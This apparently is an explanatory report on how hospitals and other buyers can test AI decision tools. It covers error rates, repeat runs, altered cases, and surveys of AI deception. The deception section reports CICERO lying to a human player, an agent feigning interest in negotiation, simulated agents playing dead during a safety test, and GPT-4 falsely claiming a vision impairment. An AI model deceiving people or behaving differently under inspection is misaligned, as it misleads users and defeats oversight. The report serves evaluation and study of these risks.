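| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Average score if errors cost nothing | 0.24 | 0.22 |
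| Average score if each error costs 3 | −2.01 | −0.56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, both models score below 0, which is what a system that never answers would score.

Nobody had told those two models about a penalty. In a follow-up experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told four leading models of late 2025 the scoring rule. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose, but all four still scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points. The experiment changed the models' instructions but not their training, so it cannot show how much less they would guess if developers had graded them differently from the start. Buyers can still act on the argument by asking vendors for the shares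 of right, wrong and unanswered questions instead of a single accuracy figure.

### Consistent and erratic errors

Some errors recur every time someone enters the same case, and others come and go. Hägele and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a patient needs a doctor now, and "doctor now" is scored as 1 and "can wait" as 0. If the system answers "doctor now" in eight runs out of ten, its average answer is 0.8. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so 80% of the error is erratic. If the system answers "can wait" all ten times, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0, so the error is entirely consistent.

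Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times on several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. A larger share of the models' errors was erratic when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, the larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger versions tended to make less consistent errors, though this trend was less clear.

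Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found something similar for short factual questions. Larger models made far fewer erratic errors, but they repeated the same wrong answer in all 15 extra samples on as many questions as smaller models did, or slightly more. So a hospital should expect different errors from different uses. A capable model that looks up a drug's usual dose will probably make few mistakes but repeat them, while an agent that works through a patient's whole history in fifty steps is more likely to fail in a new way each time.

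Asking a system the same question several times can reveal erratic errors, because the answers disagree. Taking the majority answer can also reduce those errors. If each run is right 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority answer of five runs is right 94% of the time. But if each run is right only 30% of the time, the majority answer is right only 16% of the time. Disagreement among the runs is still a useful warning in that case. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1, so no vote among those answers could have produced it.

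This check doesn't catch consistent errors. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that treats disagreement between samples as a sign of error. They measured how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on erratic errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones. Statistical predictors usually return the same number for the same entries, so running them again reveals nothing.

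To find a consistent error, someone has to compare the answer with the truth or with an independent source. A second model can help. When one model in Tan and colleagues' study repeated a wrong answer, a model from another developer consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models tend to make the same errors when they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. Two of the best models may therefore agree on a wrong answer more often than the 9.6% figure suggests.

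Voting is also of little use once a system acts in the world. After an agent has sent a patient home, it cannot go back, make the decision four more times and follow the majority.

### Testing the system on local cases

The hospital should start with its own patients. It can take several hundred consecutive visits, with the words the patients typed, and have senior doctors judge them blind, as in the comparison with nurses. The visits should be consecutive because staff who pick cases by hand tend to choose memorable ones and leave out the vague complaints that make up most of a day's work.

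It then has to test the whole product as staff will use it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a puzzle test when run with the organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A vendor's figures for the underlying model may therefore be a poor guide to how the tablet will perform.

Next, staff should run each case many times, first with identical text and then with different wording but the same medical facts. The invented results below are for four patients who all needed a doctor immediately.

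| Patient | "Doctor now" in 20 identical runs | "Doctor now" in 20 rewordings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing chest pain | 20 | 20 | Reliable on this case |
| Slurred speech | 14 | 13 | Erratic error |
| Severe abdominal pain | 20 | 9 | Sensitivity to wording |
| Jaw pain and nausea | 0 | 0 | Consistent error |

A single run of each case would probably have found only the last problem. Ten runs are often too few as well, since a failure that occurs in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of being missed in ten runs and a 21% chance of being missed in 30. Spreading the runs over several days also helps, because a chatbot's answers can change overnight, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests.

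Extra runs do not add patients, however. Testing the tool 20 times on each of 50 urgent patients produces 1,000 results, but they still cover only 50 people. The 52% miss rate for ChatGPT Health had the same weakness, since it was based on just four cases.

The hospital should also break the results down by age, sex, language, type of complaint and any other factor that might matter. Suppose the tool misses 10 of 100 urgent patients, 80 of whom are fluent in the tablet's language. The misses could be 4 of the 80 fluent patients (5%) and 6 of the other 20 (30%), a difference that the overall rate of 10% doesn't show. Automated methods known as slice discovery search for groups of cases on which a model tends to fail. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) warns that the weaknesses these methods find in one model are unlikely to transfer to another, so the hospital would have to repeat the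 search if it changed products. Anyone who compares twenty groups will probably find one that looks bad by chance, and should confirm the result on new patients before acting on it.

Finally, someone with medical training should read the worst errors one by one. Two tools can each miss 5 of 50 urgent patients, yet one asks all 5 to wait half an hour while the other tells them to go home. Reading the errors also suggests causes, which staff can test by changing one detail at a time. If the patient with jaw pain gets "doctor now" when staff change only the recorded sex from female to male, the tool has probably learned to associate heart attacks with men.

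### How a test can mislead

A system can do well on a test because it has already seen the answers. The text that language models train on includes many published exam questions and case reports with their solutions. A model that has memorised a case can give the right diagnosis without being able to diagnose new patients. Kelly and colleagues guard against this by publishing only about a fifth of their prompts. A hospital can test the model on records that have never been online and were created after the model's training data ends. For a statistical predictor, the hospital should make sure that no patient's visits appear in both the training and the test records.

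The same problem can develop after the purchase. If the hospital sends the vendor all the cases the tool got wrong, and the vendor tunes the tool on them, the next test on those cases will show a large improvement whether or not new patients benefit. The hospital should keep some cases for testing and never share them with the vendor.

A test may include too few rare cases to show how often the tool misses them. If it includes only six urgent patients over 80 and the tool flags all of them, the true miss rate in that group could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 such patients without a miss, which the hospital can collect from several years of records. Adding them does not distort the estimate of sensitivity, but it makes urgent cases more common in the test than in practice, so staff have to use the real base rate to recalculate the share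 of flags that are right.

Even a well-designed test applies only to the version that the hospital tested. Губайловский's Russian-language *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses, including sycophancy, had grown worse. An old test can therefore overstate some of a new model's weaknesses and understate others.

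Vendors can also change the model behind a product without changing its name, and Rojas notes that scores shift with the amount of computing a model uses for each answer. The hospital's contract should require notice of either change, and staff should then rerun the cases they kept back. They need to compare results patient by patient as well as in total, because an update that fixes five misses and causes five new ones leaves the miss rate unchanged.

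## Testing whether the system grasps the situation

A nurse at the desk uses facts that aren't on the tablet and knows which facts matter for this patient tonight. Those facts and that knowledge are the context of the decision.

The context includes what a model will be used for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, the computer scientist Rich Caruana (2022) points out that a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die can suit a health insurer but still need repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment. The insurer wants to know how patients fare under their usual care, while the doctor needs to know what would happen if that care changed.

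Other facts are missing because nobody thinks to write them down. "Come back if it gets worse" is reasonable advice for most people with a sprain, but less so for someone who lives alone, an hour away, without a car.

People also know what is normal where they are. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with members of the British public in which a chatbot recommended an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) describes a test for this kind of mistake. The researchers ask Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about individual US states' policies and separately count the wrong answers that would have been right for another state. A hospital could likewise count wrong answers that would have been right at another hospital.

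Finally, people know when a rule should give way. Patients may have to finish a form before they see a nurse, but not if they collapse while filling it in. Medical chatbots are usually supposed to follow the evidence they receive, and *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tests the limits of that rule. The researchers edit reports of clinical trials, replacing the treatment that doctors tested with another, in some cases a poison. A chatbot that only followed the edited evidence would recommend the poison.

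### Missing facts and misused facts

When a system gets a case wrong, staff need to find out whether it lacked a fact or had the fact and misused it. The tablet lacked the information that the man with the headache took a blood thinner. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the opposite failure. A user told a chatbot called Noni that they had just lost their job and asked for a list of tall bridges nearby. The chatbot provided the list, although the message would have made most people worry about suicide.

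Newer models can misuse facts too. In one example from *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), GPT-5.4 retrieved the right hospital record but mistook a procedure's position in a list for the number of times it had happened. The researchers chose the example to illustrate a mechanism, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Staff can usually tell whether the system lacked a fact or failed to use it if they add the fact and run the case again. If the answer becomes right, the fact was missing. If it stays wrong, more information of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the vendor has to change how the system uses that information.

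### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN was a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The doctor typed single words or standard phrases in answer to questions about the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria. MYCIN compared these answers with its rules, which each paired a pattern with an action, and recommended antibiotics. When used as intended, it scored better than medical students and practising doctors, and about as well as specialists working under the same conditions.

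*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes what happens if a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes severe diarrhoea, and the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were over.

MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness or death. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy explains that the program did not predict what a treatment would do to the patient. He also knew of no AI system that could properly represent two things happening at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid, and more rules about antibiotics would not have given MYCIN that ability.

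McCarthy nevertheless thought MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits. A doctor would know the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. The same advice would be far more dangerous to a patient reading it on a phone, so a good record among doctors does not justify giving a system to the public.

A current language model would probably mention fluids, because any textbook account of cholera does. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam. The greater risk now comes from facts that are in neither textbooks nor the record.

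### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared models built with eight methods from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested on 4,352 others. About 11% of the patients died. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

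*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one of the methods produced rules that people could read. From one of the project's datasets, this method learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The 46 facts the researchers used about each patient did not include the treatment that followed.

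Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die in hospital. A model given only the 5% and 11% figures will rate asthmatic patients as being at lower risk. That prediction is accurate only while they receive intensive care, so if the hospital acts on it and sends them home, their death rate will rise to 20%.

Testing the models on more hospital patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Cooper and colleagues openly assumed that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which was false for patients with asthma. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, had already warned that they had to make the same assumption because they had records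 only of hospital patients.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which are hard to interpret. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The team still decided against using neural networks on patients because, although they knew ways to correct the asthma pattern, they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have had low death rates because doctors treated them aggressively. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

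Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate type of readable model on the 14,199 patients from Cooper's study, and the asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected a similar cause. In this model, an expert can set the contribution of asthma to zero or change it so that it raises the predicted risk. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related facts such as wheezing.

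### What would count as understanding

People disagree about whether any of these systems understand what they process. The dispute matters in practice because it concerns what evidence would justify relying on a system in a situation where nobody has tested it.

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Stokel-Walker that AI "doesn't understand the world because it doesn't inhabit it". The best argument for this view is that people write down only a small part of what they know, because their readers have learned the rest from experience. A triage manual is unlikely to mention that a man who grips the desk while saying he is fine is probably unwell. A system that learned from text has to infer such things, and will be least reliable about the things people had the least reason to write down.

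The reply is that people also know a lot about things they have never experienced. A doctor who has never seen cholera can learn from a book that the patient needs fluids. If understanding strictly requires living in the world, success at a task can never count as evidence of it. That makes the view hard to test, but it is still a good guide to where to look for failures.

Others hold that understanding a concept means being able to use it across varied tasks. This is how teachers judge people. A student nurse who can define shock but fails to recognise it in a patient has not understood it. Anyone can test for this ability, whatever the system is made of. But people also apply concepts unevenly, and nobody can test a system on every task, so the tester has to choose a few to represent the rest, and the tasks that work for student nurses may not work for software.

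A third position is that whether a system "understands" matters less than how well it performs in the case at hand. A pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen through a fingertip, understands nothing, and nurses rely on it because it has a long record of working. The survey *AI Deception* similarly judges deception by its effects. But the pneumonia models also performed very well on thousands of patients. A good record supports reliance only in situations like those already tested, and new ones regularly come up at a triage desk.

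For a narrow task with stable inputs, a record of good performance is enough. For an open-ended task such as triage, a hospital also needs evidence that the system still performs well when someone deliberately varies the case, as the second view requires. The hospital can collect that evidence without settling what understanding is.

Models in 2026 prove major theorems, so the gap is not in reasoning generally. A theorem's statement defines the problem completely, and whether a proof is right doesn't depend on the reader's situation. But "mild headache" leaves out most of what determines the right answer, and the system has to notice that something is missing.

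### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

They express this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* for which

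if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers every question in *S* correctly has therefore understood the concept. But a language model whose interpretation lies outside *H* may answer all of *S* correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages.

To measure it, they asked seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. When judging whether an example fitted the concept, the models were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper reports this as 0.55 because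 it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.) They also failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% when editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that it did not rhyme.

Requiring a model to judge several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, only modestly improved its results on further questions. A hospital should therefore not conclude much from a sales demonstration in which the tool explains "red flag symptoms" and then handles a few cases well.

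The researchers did not test people on the same tasks, and relied on examples to argue that a person who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. All seven models are also old, which limits what the study shows about systems on sale now. The best models now get nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy prompts right, so the failure rates may well be much lower today, but that test did not compare how models define concepts with how they use them.

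### When the familiar answer is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Stanford Medicine describes. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test and replaced the right answer to each with "none of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models answered the original and altered versions of these 68 questions.

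| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through each case should do equally well on both versions, and that the drop in scores suggests the models rely on familiar patterns. That is probably part of the explanation, but the new version is also harder, because the model has to reject every specific answer instead of recognising a good one. Doctors might lose some points too, but the study did not test any.

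DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least, so newer reasoning models may do better still. Successors to two of the other models certainly have more medical knowledge. *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* reports that GPT-5 scored 87.6% on 209 questions about kidney medicine, against 69.9% for GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.7%, against 62.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But these were ordinary exam questions, so the results can't show how the newer models would perform with the replacement.

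Success on written questions also does not reliably carry over to triage. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* cites a study in which GPT-5's Instant mode correctly answered 88.5% of guideline-based radiology questions. In another study the paper cites, the same mode's ratings of how urgent emergency patients were agreed poorly with doctors' ratings.

### The public and the chatbot

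Bean and colleagues tested how language models perform when an ordinary person has to supply the facts. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

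When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases, worse than people without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in under 44.2%, no better than people without a chatbot.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, compared with 94.9% when given the full scenario. Many participants then left the right condition out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

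In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people began with only part of the necessary information. A doctor would have asked for the rest, but only seven of the 16 added more symptoms later. The models could also respond very differently to nearly the same facts. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

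The participants acted out written scenarios. People who were really ill might have given more detail, or been too distressed to do so. The researchers collected the data in 2024, and all three models are now outdated. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them will do better. A buyer should ask for results from real users of the current version.

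### Changing and removing facts

A hospital can test for these problems by making small changes to a case. It starts with a case on which its doctors agree, then makes three new versions:

- Change an irrelevant fact. The result should stay the same.
- Change a decisive fact. The result should change, and in the right direction.
- Remove a necessary fact. The system should ask for it or pass the case to a person.

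The doctors should write down the right response to each version before anyone runs it, because a fluent explanation from the system can make almost any result look reasonable afterwards. They need all the versions because a tool that always answered "can wait" would pass the version with an irrelevant change, and one that always asked for more details would pass the version with information removed.

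In the starting version, the man who bumped his head types that he is 45, hit his head on a cupboard this morning, has a mild headache, did not black out and takes no medicines. The doctors agree that he can wait. For the irrelevant change, the cupboard becomes a shelf. For the decisive change, he says he takes a blood thinner, and the doctors agree that he should see someone immediately. For the removal, staff delete the words about medicines. The table gives invented results for two tools, showing the number of right responses in 20 runs.

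| Version | Right response | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | "Can wait" | 20 | 20 |
| Shelf instead of cupboard | "Can wait" | 20 | 19 |
| Takes a blood thinner | "Doctor now" | 19 | 4 |
| Nothing about medicines | Asks about medicines or calls a nurse | 2 | 17 |

Tool A uses the fact when it has it but rarely asks for it when it is missing, so a compulsory question about medicines would fix most of the problem. The same question would do little for tool B, which usually asks for the fact already but then doesn't use the answer. The hospital could add a fixed rule that sends every patient with a head injury who takes a blood thinner to a doctor, but it should expect tool B to ignore other important facts too. If the hospital had only tested the tools with the fact removed, tool B would have looked safer than tool A.

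Real systems can fail under even the simplest of these changes. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling the answer options to medical questions changed 59.1% of a model's answers, although the order of the options has no bearing on which one is correct.

*CUE-R* (2026) applies a similar method to evidence that a model retrieves from documents. GPT-5.2 answered 69 of 100 questions correctly with the original evidence and 67 when the researchers duplicated some of it. Its score fell to 48 when they removed evidence and to 49 when they replaced it. The drop shows that the model used the evidence, but not whether it noticed that evidence was missing. A hospital should therefore count how often its system asks for the missing fact, as well as how often it answers correctly.

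The method also works on statistical predictors and would have exposed the problem with the pneumonia models. Changing "asthma" from no to yes lowered the predicted risk, which any doctor would have recognised as wrong. Removing a fact reveals another flaw. The database recorded missing values as normal, and the model that Caruana and colleagues trained predicted a lower risk for patients who had not had a particular blood test that can indicate kidney damage, probably because doctors tended not to order it for people who looked well. If a nurse forgot to enter the result for a very sick patient, the model would lower that patient's predicted risk too. Such a predictor cannot ask for the missing value, so its developers should make it withhold the estimate or warn the user when an important value is missing.

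The facts to change depend on the decision. A lender testing the system could change the applicant's street name, then change a permanent job to a contract that ends next month, then remove the detail that shows whether the stated income is monthly or annual.

The test's main limit is that people can only change facts they think of. The hospital should ask the nurses who work at the desk what they would want to know about each patient, since the doctors who write the cases may never have seen the waiting room on a Saturday night. It should also let volunteers describe the cases in their own words. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people had, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

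## Weighing what surveys of AI deception have found

A tool can have every relevant fact and still mislead people if its training rewarded misleading them. The triage tool that reassured more patients when the waiting room was full was hypothetical, but several surveys have collected evidence on whether real systems behave like that.

### Five surveys with many of the same cases

Park and colleagues released the oldest of the five main surveys as a preprint in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024. Its newest examples involve GPT-4, so it is best read as history. Park and colleagues ask whether people would call an AI's behaviour deceptive if a human did the same, to avoid arguing over whether software has beliefs.

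Chen and colleagues, writing in November 2025, also require the false belief to make somebody act in a way that benefits the system. In a brief dated 19 March 2026 on its *Publications* page, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board focuses on what a system conveys about itself.

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define manipulation as persuasion that covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and deception as manipulation through false beliefs. They reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can produce true output but selectively produce false output when an instruction or reward favours it. The journal version of their review, *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), concludes that models are already roughly as persuasive as untrained people.

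Shi and colleagues (April 2026) started from Park's definition and surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They distinguish three ways to mislead: stating something false, leaving out something relevant, and saying something true in a way that suggests something false.

| Survey | What counts as deception | Evidence covered | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
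| Park and colleagues | A regular pattern of producing false beliefs that serves an outcome other than truth | Over a dozen systems, many trained to win games | Various AI systems have learned to deceive, and regulators should treat such systems as high-risk or ban them |
| Chen and colleagues | A signal that misleads the receiver into acting to the system's benefit | Language models, agents and game-playing systems | Capable systems with an incentive "inevitably" deceive when conditions trigger it |
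| Jones and Bergen | Covert influence through false beliefs, including hallucinations | Experiments on persuasion and deception by language models | The risks are serious, but the size of the effect on society is unclear |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Misleading others about what the system knows, intends or can do | Specialised and general-purpose systems | Detection and control are not keeping pace |
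| Shi and colleagues | Output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, including hallucinations | 50 benchmarks | Tests concentrate on false statements and neglect other ways to mislead |

Agreement among these surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on each other and on the same episodes. The UN board lists both Park's and Chen's surveys as resources. Shi and colleagues repeat two of Park's best-known cases, and Chen and colleagues repeat another.

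The evidence also doesn't support Chen's word "inevitably", because a collection of cases in which systems deceived cannot show that every capable system with the same incentive did so.

### Games, a negotiation and a CAPTCHA

Meta built CICERO to win at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and conquer territory. But the company also wanted it to be honest, so it trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of the game records and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

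Park and colleagues read transcripts of CICERO's games. In one, CICERO was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The order of the messages rules out the explanation that CICERO made an honest promise and later found a better move. CICERO misled the human playing England, and that person's false belief improved CICERO's position in the game.

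Another example from Park and colleagues is weaker. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where CICERO had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They suggest that this may have helped by making CICERO seem human. But CICERO learned from human players' messages, so it could have produced the excuse simply because people write such excuses.

Other game-playing systems learned to mislead without using words. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to win StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see the whole map. It learned to distract opponents by sending troops towards places it was not going to attack. Pluribus, a poker system from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, made large bets with weak cards, and professional players folded. The opponents in both cases had agreed to play a game in which bluffing is normal, whereas a patient using a triage tablet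 has not agreed to be misled.

In an experiment closer to ordinary business, researchers at Meta trained a system to bargain with people over a set of items. It learned to feign interest in items it did not value so that it could later give them up as an apparent compromise. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had designed it to deceive. Training rewarded it for the deal it reached, and misleading the other person helped it get a better one.

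In another of Park's cases, researchers ran a simulation in which software agents copied themselves, and used a safety test to remove the ones that copied themselves fastest. The agents that survived had learned to play dead during the test. Anyone who keeps adjusting a system until it passes an inspection may only be teaching it to behave differently during inspections.

In the most famous case of AI deception, GPT-4 had a task that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. A worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit solved it after GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. Nobody is known to have told GPT-4 to lie, but *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) adds details that retellings often omit. A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser because GPT-4 could not. The prompts and transcript are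 not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. The episode shows that GPT-4 could come up with a useful falsehood to tell a real person, but not how much help it needed.

### The signaller, the receiver and the gain

Chen and colleagues borrow their definition from biology, where an animal can deceive without anyone having to decide what it intended. At time *t*, a signaller sends a signal *Y*ₜ. The receiver forms a belief *X*ₜ and takes an action *A*ₜ. The signal is deceptive if:

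- the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain
- the action is reasonable for someone who holds that belief
- the belief conflicts with what the signaller itself believes.

In the invented hospital, the signal is "can wait, this is usually nothing serious", the patient's belief is "I am not in danger", and the patient's action is going home. The gain is a shorter queue, which the vendor's tuning rewards.

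The last condition is the hardest to check. It compares the patient's belief with the system's own, not with the truth. A reassurance could therefore be deceptive even if the patient turned out to be fine, as long as the tool had rated the risk as high. Applying the definition does not depend on proving intention, but it still takes some evidence of what the system would have concluded without the incentive. The hospital's earlier test, which varies only the recorded queue, can provide that evidence.

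Chen and colleagues also describe three conditions that combine to produce deception. The system must have an incentive, which can come from deceptive examples in the training data, a badly chosen reward, or a goal that it learned in training and applies where it does not fit. It must also be capable of deceiving, which requires information about its situation, some ability to plan and a way to act. Finally, there must be a trigger, such as weak supervision, an unfamiliar situation or pressure.

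The hospital can therefore intervene in three ways. It can remove the incentive by not tuning the tool on queue length. It can reduce the capability by taking queue length out of the tool's inputs, although the tool may still infer that the room is full because it is Saturday night. It can address the trigger by having a nurse review reassurances on busy nights. Removing the incentive is the most dependable option, because the other two leave the incentive to mislead in place.

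### When a made-up citation is deception

A lawyer asks a research tool for a precedent, and the tool cites a case that does not exist. Chen and colleagues would normally call this a hallucination, even if the lawyer is impressed and rates the answer highly.

A law firm can test for each of the three signs of deception. To find out whether false citations are more common when they benefit the AI, it can compare answers to questions where users reward citations with answers to questions where they don't. To find out whether false citations recur, it can ask many similar questions for which no precedent exists, and repeat them after each update. To measure the effect on lawyers, it can show some of them an answer with the false citation and others the same answer without it, then compare how many in each group would rely on the answer.

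Evidence that a model's output misled someone is weak evidence of deception by itself, because an innocent hallucination can also persuade a lawyer. It matters more whether the model gains from the false belief. Kalai and colleagues found that most tests of models reward guessing, but a test with an answer key gives points only for right guesses, so the model gains nothing by fooling people. A human rater who believes an invented case is real and gives it a high score is rewarding the model for that false belief. If developers train the model on those ratings, invented citations can become deception as Chen and colleagues define it.

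A law firm should therefore ask whether the people who rated the tool's answers during training checked the citations. If they did not, teaching the model more law may not remove the incentive.

### Examples without a denominator

Cases like these can show that a behaviour is possible. The better ones also show what conditions produced it, such as a reward for winning combined with information that the opponent cannot see. But they cannot show how often the behaviour occurs, because ten deceptive transcripts might come from 20 conversations or from a million. Estimating the rate requires a count of all the occasions on which the behaviour could have occurred.

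Surveys of AI deception overrepresent striking results, because researchers publish and cite them more readily than uneventful ones. A deception rate measured in the game Diplomacy also does not carry over to a clinic or a court, where the rewards, the users and the chances of being caught are different.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence from a range of studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Seven of the studies bear on strategic deception. Three raters judged whether each study measured deception, whether it covered enough of the behaviour and whether its results would hold in real use. Four provided "weakly plausible" evidence that models deceive strategically, two were too flawed to support more than speculation, and one found evidence against it. No study in the review, including those on other topics, earned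 the top grade for how well its results would carry over to real use.

"Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence and does not mean that deception is unlikely. The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues also point out that the most realistic tests may be irresponsible to run. For example, a hospital should not test a possibly deceptive agent by letting it manage real emergencies.

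Whether it is enough to know that AI systems can deceive, or necessary to know how often they do, depends on the decision. If one deceptive report could cause an explosion at a chemical plant, knowing that such reports are possible is enough to justify a mechanical safety valve. A hospital choosing between two triage tools needs to know how often each one produces deceptive reports.

### Wrong answers to harmless questions

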